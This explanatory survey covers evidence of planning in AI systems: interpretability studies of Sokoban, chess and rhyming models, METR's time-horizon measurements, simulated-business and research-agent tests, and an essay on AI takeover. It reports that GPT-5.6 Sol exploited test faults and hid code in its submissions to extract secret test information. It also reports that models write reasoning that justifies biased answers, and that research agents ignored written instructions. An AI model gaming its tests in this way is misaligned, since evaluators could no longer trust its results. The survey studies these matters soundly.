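Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given an explicit world model or search procedure. Its network does three rounds of computation before each move and carries information from one move to the next.

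Bush and colleagues looked for evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They worked in three stages:

1. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did either. The probes did much better with the agent's activations than with the board alone, which suggests that they were reading the agent's predictions rather than solving the puzzle themselves.
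2. They drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the agent abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.
3. They built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They altered its activations to mark that route as one it would never use, and to point it towards the start of the long one.

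The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. Bush and colleagues changed either the agent's own path or the path it pushed a box along, with 200 levels of each type. For comparison, they steered with random directions of about the same strength.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, directions from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
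| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, directions from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole level, so these results show more than a single disrupted move. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around when the probes could decode its routes well.

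Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Its memory consists of 96 grids of activations, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of these grids, which they call path channels, the numbers represent future movements. For example, a high number in a "down" grid means that the agent will push a box down from that square. The network builds a route like this:

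1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but that explains only part of the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

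A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, earlier probes relied partly on grids that merely correlated with the plan. Using those probes to steer the agent's next movement succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for changing the relevant path channels directly.

As the network extends a path step by step, it encodes where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a transition model. Richens and colleagues had proved that sufficiently competent agents must contain such a model, but their theorem left open whether the agents use it to plan. This agent does use its model to plan, although nobody designed it to. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

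The researchers also describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Training penalised every extra step, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one.

Sokoban is an easy setting for learning this kind of planning. The agent sees the whole board, and the rules never change. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied had trained for 250 million steps. They also report planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

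### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero's neural networks can play strongly without an external search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether one of these networks looks ahead internally.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the network of the chess engine Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square, so if it looks ahead, the activations for h4 might already contain information about the rook move before the knight has moved.

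To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed puzzle into the original. Overwriting the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most influential square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

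A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, while probes trained on an untrained copy of the network reached 15%. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking a single connection between the landing squares of the first and third moves had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, although Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that it solved correctly. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

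Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead had not failed in these puzzles, because the future moves were still present in the activations and still affected the output. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

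Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So a network may work out the correct plan and still fail at a task because it does not follow that plan.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and it cannot change what it has written. Rhyming poetry is therefore a convenient test of whether it plans. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line, but the model must write several other words first.

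Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing the word "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of its reply. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote "green" instead of a rhyme.

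Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as the end. The comparison with a starving animal disappeared, and the model wrote words that led to "habit" instead. This suggests that the model had selected the last word in advance and chose the earlier words to fit it.

The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a few persuasive examples, from one closed model, that outside researchers cannot reproduce. Anthropic also says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

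### Planning forwards and backwards

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. Both concern an internal representation of a word or idea that the model has not yet written:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

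The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" might meet only the first condition. A model could represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation could cause it to write "Austin" later. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the model does not need to prepare for "Austin".

When a language model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is correct. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, makes this choice. They used a tool that breaks activations down into "features", each of which ideally responds to one concept. The words about financial records activate features for "accountant", which activate features that make "an" more likely, so the model writes "an" and then "accountant".

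When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero in examples like this, the model became less likely to write "an". In examples where models had wrongly favoured "a", making the equivalent features five times stronger greatly increased the probability of "an". The same interventions barely affected sentences that needed "a". Since "a" is much more common, a model can usually get it right by default.

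They considered two simpler explanations. First, the "accountant" features might directly raise the probability of "an", without any intermediate step. But the effect became much weaker when they held all the other features fixed, so it depends largely on the features in between. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. A similar explanation is less plausible for their second task, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is 1 dog left" rather than "there are".

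Performance on the first task depended strongly on model size. All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When the answer was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy rose with the 4- and 8-billion models and exceeded 80% with the 14-billion model. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the small models' failures, because in the dog task they could work out the right number and still write "there are 1 dog".

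Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Qwen-3 14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seemed to begin the second line with little planning for how it would end. Near the end, features that track position in the line caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound for the rhyme.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the second line also changed. But when the researchers removed the last word and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, it was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original wording as after the new wording. So they found little sign of backward planning, which requires the new wording to prepare for the new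 rhyme.

The researchers did find hints of shorter plans. In a small minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, a feature for a particular word became active before a phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers activated features like these while the models continued ordinary stories, some outputs included a whole phrase leading up to the feature's word. This happened more often in larger models.

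### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added it to the model's activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

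Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the end of a line make its intended rhyme more likely. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete the second line. All 23 models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the researchers conclude that latent planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

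The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is partly about the standard of proof, since it is easier to do better than chance than to show that a changed line prepares for its new ending better than the old line did. The rate could also exceed chance without planning, because both lines share a subject. A first line about the night might be followed by other words about darkness, which would make "light" a likely ending. But Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two wordings, which could have hidden a small benefit from the new one.

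The strength of the evidence also depends on where researchers intervene. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line might only change what the model retrieves when it later attends to that word to find a rhyme. A model that did no planning until the end of the second line would then switch rhymes too. If changing the activations at the line break switches the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model carries the rhyme forward, because the line break has no sound of its own.

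In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared activations at the line break and at the next word in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families, these activations held clearly more information about the rhyme than those at the next word. As a control, Ma and Rui tried to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

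Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of similar prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear". After patching from the "fear" version, a model given the "fright" version wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Nearly all the models with at least 3 billion parameters often switched rhymes when the patch was applied to the last word of the line. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly did so when it was applied to the line break. At the most effective of that model's 62 layers, patching the line break redirected 63% of its rhymes (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

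In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. The other models also had rhyme information at the line break, but Ma and Rui found almost no sign that those models used it there.

The interval is wide because the patching test used only five pairs of prompts. A steering test with much more data gave the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% in Gemma-3-27B. Neither test shows that the words before the rhyme lead up to it, so Gemma-3-27B meets the forward condition more clearly than the backward one. The model might carry forward only the sound it has to match, without choosing a word.

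### From a line of verse to a day's work

All these plans are short when measured in steps. The Sokoban agent's plans can last until the end of a level, and Leela's can extend seven moves ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, while "accountant" comes one word after the choice between "a" and "an". None of these studies tests whether a system can maintain a plan over hours of work while conditions change.

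The language models in these studies are also smaller or older than the most capable ones now in use, so their limits may not apply to newer systems. Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning improved with size. They also suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on language models to plan backwards. In this training, the model predicts each word of a human-written text, then sees the correct word before predicting the next, so a badly chosen "a" does not affect what follows. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, as the Sokoban agent did, and may therefore face more pressure to plan.

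Some critics doubt that latent planning can extend very far. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could work out a long and complicated plan before writing its next word. The argument is weaker against a model that writes out its reasoning, since each extra token gives it more time to compute. The text can also remain available after a scaffold starts a new session and the model's earlier activations are gone.

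Plans that last for hours are therefore likely to be at least partly written down, in the model's reasoning or in a task list. But a written plan may not be what guides the system. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a forum post about the Haiku research, compares this behaviour to rhyming, because in both cases the model settles on an ending and then finds steps that lead to it. The reasoning text may then be the product of a latent plan, even though it looks like the plan itself.

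Interventions could help to tell these possibilities apart. Take again the agent that has to copy a database before it closes, this time at noon. Early in the morning it writes "copy the database" in its notes, and it makes the copy at eleven. Researchers could rerun the job with these changes:

- They could delete the note and the reasoning behind it. If the agent still made the copy, it would either have kept the plan in its activations or have worked it out again.
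- They could change the note to name a different database. If the agent copied that one, the written plan would be guiding its actions.
- They could leave the text alone and alter the agent's internal representation of the closure. If it then stopped making the copy, that representation would be guiding an action in preparation for a later need, much as "accountant" guides the choice of "an".
- They could restart the agent at ten o'clock with only its notes. If it made the copy only when the notes mentioned it, the plan would have survived as text.

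The third change would be the hardest. Hanna and Ameisen could trace the choice of "an" back from a single word, but a decision such as copying a database may involve hundreds of tokens, and a hidden goal may never appear as a particular word. They suggest finding a pattern of activations that corresponds to the whole decision and tracing its causes from there. Researchers have rarely tried this, and few have the tools to do it in large open models.

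## What long tasks show about planning

Researchers can rarely trace a plan inside a large model through hours of work, so most evidence about long tasks comes from whether an agent finishes them. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses the length of tasks agents can complete as the time skilled humans need for them. It rose from a few minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. Better planning could explain the rise, but so could fewer mistakes at each step or better recovery from mistakes.

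### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and calculated it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data to a new format, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
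2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.
3. They ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task.

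The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 100 minutes and β is 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 20-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a 500-minute one, so its 80% time horizon is 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

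How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested some repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

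The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results on the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite. For 29% of these tasks, the length was set by an expert instead of by timed attempts. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could make the first jump with little improvement in any ability, including planning.

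### From minutes to more than 16 hours

The table combines METR's figures with several that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from its chart.

| Model | Released or added | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
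| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR has revised its tasks and calculations over time, so small differences between models mean little.

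The newest values are very uncertain. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and it is running out of them. Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

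Cheating also complicated METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any other public model METR had run with the same scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
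| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The cheating may also have involved some foresight. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. Such a submission is useful only if the model can use the information later, so a run that METR counts as a failure could involve more foresight than a success without cheating.

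METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

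### How small errors add up

Simple arithmetic shows how a time horizon could grow quickly without better planning. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to 50% when:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of getting every step right falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, to 138 at 99.5% and 277 at 99.75%. On a test of single steps, each of these improvements would be less than one percentage point.

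Now suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but detects and repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm. Only 0.1% of steps then contain an error that ruins the task, so the agent also reaches 693 steps. Adapting during execution has helped it as much as making a tenth as many errors would have. When the two improvements are combined, their effects multiply, as the table shows.

| Steps with an error | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
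|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 69,314 steps |

Repair works only if the agent notices an error while it is still easy to undo. A programmer can easily correct a mistyped command, but a firm that has signed a ten-year lease often can't easily get out of it.

Kwa and colleagues found signs that models had become better at recovering from mistakes. They sorted 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to cause. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's. Poor planning or choice of tools caused four of GPT-4's and six of o1's. The two sets are not directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, o1's progress seems to owe a lot to adaptation. Kwa and colleagues list adaptation among the main causes of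 longer horizons, along with reliability, logical reasoning and tool use.

The compounding formula does not fully explain METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks whether agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work. If they did, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times as long. METR also reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, then over METR's usual six runs it would always succeed on only 1.6% of tasks and always fail on another 1.6%.

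Many failures would recur on another attempt because some tasks require something the agent lacks. That could be planning, but it could also be technical knowledge or skill with a particular tool.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from a long task to see how well models would do the rest. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

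Most of the models completed the first turn almost perfectly. But even the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although the task didn't require them to have extra knowledge or make a plan.

Accuracy also fell as a run went on, so the models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. When the record had no mistakes, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes it had, the more new ones the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors.

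Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was full of wrong answers as when it was correct. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six numbers when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add up more than 100. At an 80% success rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

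GPT-5 therefore had a horizon 18 times as long as Gemini's on a task where both received the complete plan. This doesn't prove that METR's horizons grew for the same reason. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and their scoring gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Their result does weaken the argument, often made by critics of language models, that a model must be unable to reason if it fails when a simple task gets longer. In one well-known set of puzzles, models had followed the right method for many steps before they went wrong, so Sinha and colleagues attribute those failures to execution.

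### Whether long tasks require foresight

METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system. An agent doing this has to remember what it has tried, but it can often choose the next fix by reading the latest error message. The work would be hard to divide among several people, yet one agent could do it with little idea of what later fixes it will need.

METR's tasks also suit trial and error. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score all the tasks, none involves other agents, few limit the agent's resources, and very few penalize a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because plenty of paid software work has clear tests and is easy to retry. The objection is stronger for planning, which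 matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, and they struggled most when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information. But they improved at a similar rate on both. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of the slowdown we should expect on messy tasks if a lack of foresight limited how well agents could do on them.

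Some agents have finished much longer projects than their measured horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the conversion of a large game to another system, each of which would have taken people weeks or months. The post describes these projects as very well specified. Tests can check a compiler one feature at a time, so an agent can treat it as hundreds of small jobs and find out quickly when one goes wrong.

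The time horizon is based on how long tasks take, so it doesn't show how much they benefit from planning ahead. In one imaginary eight-hour job, a programmer fixes 48 faults in a row, each of which takes ten minutes and has its own test. In another, the programmer builds a booking system for a hotel chain. The programmer knows from the instructions that the system must eventually handle several time zones, and has to decide in the first hour how to store dates. A bad decision causes no trouble until the last hour, when it means rewriting nearly everything. Only the booking system benefits from planning for the last hour during the first.

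Even there, an AI agent might succeed without foresight, because it works much faster than a person. An agent that builds the booking system badly in one hour can rebuild it from scratch, with the time-zone problem now in its notes, and still finish before a human would. To make foresight necessary, testers would have to penalize the wasted work or prevent the agent from starting again.

A rising time horizon is good evidence that agents can do longer stretches of well-specified technical work without help. It does not show how much of the gain comes from better planning, more accurate execution or better repair of mistakes. Anyone who thought that a 12-hour software task needed long-range planning must now conclude either that the models can do enough of it or that the task never required it. METR could test whether planning has improved by giving agents pairs of tasks that take people equally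 long but differ in how soon a bad decision becomes apparent. If agents have become better at planning, their results should improve on the tasks where bad decisions become apparent late as well as on those where they become apparent quickly.

### Simulated businesses

A business is a good place to study how early choices limit later ones. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model can write emails, research products, and check its stock and money. It has to ask a second agent, which represents the physical world, to fill the machine, collect cash or change prices. Every action moves the clock forward, and the model can also wait until the next day. If it spends its money on drinks that nobody buys, it has less for the next order.

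Early models sometimes forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. A newer test, *AutoVend* (2026), makes the logistics harder by having the agent run a network of machines that share a warehouse. Stock earns nothing until it is in a machine, and every visit to a machine costs money. The agent therefore has to weigh the cost of a visit now against the sales it would lose by waiting.

Four of the five language-model agents in *AutoVend* did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-control rules. The program's designers had done the planning in advance, so a high profit would be weak evidence that an agent plans as it works. A low profit would be just as ambiguous, because the agent might have planned sensibly and then lost track of its stock.

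Testers would learn more by changing the conditions. If they announced that the warehouse would close for two weeks, a good planner would fill the machines beforehand. A system with fixed stock rules would restock as usual unless the rules covered closures.

### What the scaffold contributes

METR's time horizons measure a model and its scaffold together. Before each evaluation, METR's staff choose a suitable scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. Improving either the model or the scaffold can lengthen the horizon. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can gain a lot from software that preserves its reasoning between moves.

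Sinha and colleagues tested one such change by itself. When they removed earlier turns from the record a model could see, it copied its own mistakes less. The model and the plan stayed the same, so any extra steps it completed came from how the scaffold handled memory. Asking models to check their answers helped less reliably.

Scaffolds can also make up for a model that stops early. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model. According to its leaderboard, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time was up. A few lines of code could automate that reminder. The reminder contains no information about what to do, but the agent might achieve much more with the extra time.

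Such aids work best on tasks that give the agent feedback on its progress. A scaffold can rerun a program until it passes its tests, but it can't easily detect when an agent is working on the wrong question.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for reasoning, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference.

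The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with practical matters, such as fixing a fault in the scaffold, allowing more time and asking for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

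The agents had begun well, with hypotheses similar to those the original authors had started with. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often after small or artificial tests. It then argued that the kind of detector it had looked for could not exist, a conclusion that one of the original authors called "a huge leap". It never returned to the search, although it had more than 100 hours left.

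Both agents adapted constantly on a small scale but did not replan the project as a whole. They reran experiments, added checks and answered criticisms from AI reviewers. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started a fresh copy of themselves with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

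Their use of money and time is clearer evidence of poor foresight, since spreading a budget over six days means considering what later stages will need. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold, that agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

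That run reproduced most of the other failures as well, which makes it less likely that a poor scaffold caused them. However, Kirgis and colleagues also changed the model, so the run does not isolate the scaffold's effect. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the first scaffold after reading the logs of pilot runs, but its changes did not fix the main problems. The agents also ignored written instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so better instructions might not be enough.

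Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to present a negative result as a discovery. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Some of the team blame the agents' failures on a lack of creativity, others on poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early idea. Even an agent with excellent foresight would have abandoned good hypotheses if it could not tell a weak experiment from a strong one.

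METR's November update supports an explanation based on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes few steps that depend on one another, so a longer planning horizon would not obviously help.

Companies currently supply much of that judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. OpenAI says the system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. The announcement is evidence that AI can carry out a substantial part of a research plan, but it does not show whether AI could choose a good plan.

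Anthropic divides the work in a similar way, and AI has still sped up its progress considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks by roughly two years' worth of progress in one year, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using models as research assistants.

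## How far AI without long-range plans could change human institutions

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that most of AI's power would come from systems with short-term goals, and that people using such systems could compete successfully with an AI that had long-term plans. They expected society to divide labour between humans and AI much as OpenAI and Anthropic now do in research. AI could then change almost every kind of work and still leave strategy to humans.

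### Short-term AI and the fear of losing control

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge has to last for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. The distinction depends mainly on the delay before feedback, and also on how many people a plan involves. It does not depend on how long the work takes a person, so a "short-term AI" could do a job that takes an engineer months.

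Their sorting of occupations is rough. One reader replied that good programmers look far ahead when they choose a program's structure, while many executives focus on the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman were responding to the fear that a powerful AI with its own long-term goals could take control from humanity. They argue that this could happen only if two hypotheses are true:

- **Hypothesis 1:** there will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
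- **Hypothesis 2:** in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They accept for the sake of argument that someone could build a successful long-term AI, and argue against Hypothesis 2 instead. They think the takeover scenario depends on Hypothesis 2 because a rogue system would have to defeat humans equipped with the best short-term AI, which is harder than defeating humans as they are now.

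Hypothesis 2 may be stronger than the scenario requires. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay imagined long-term AI with only a slight advantage, about what 50% more computing power would provide. Short-term AI would still be powerful in that case, but nearly everyone might choose the better long-term AI over the safer short-term one.

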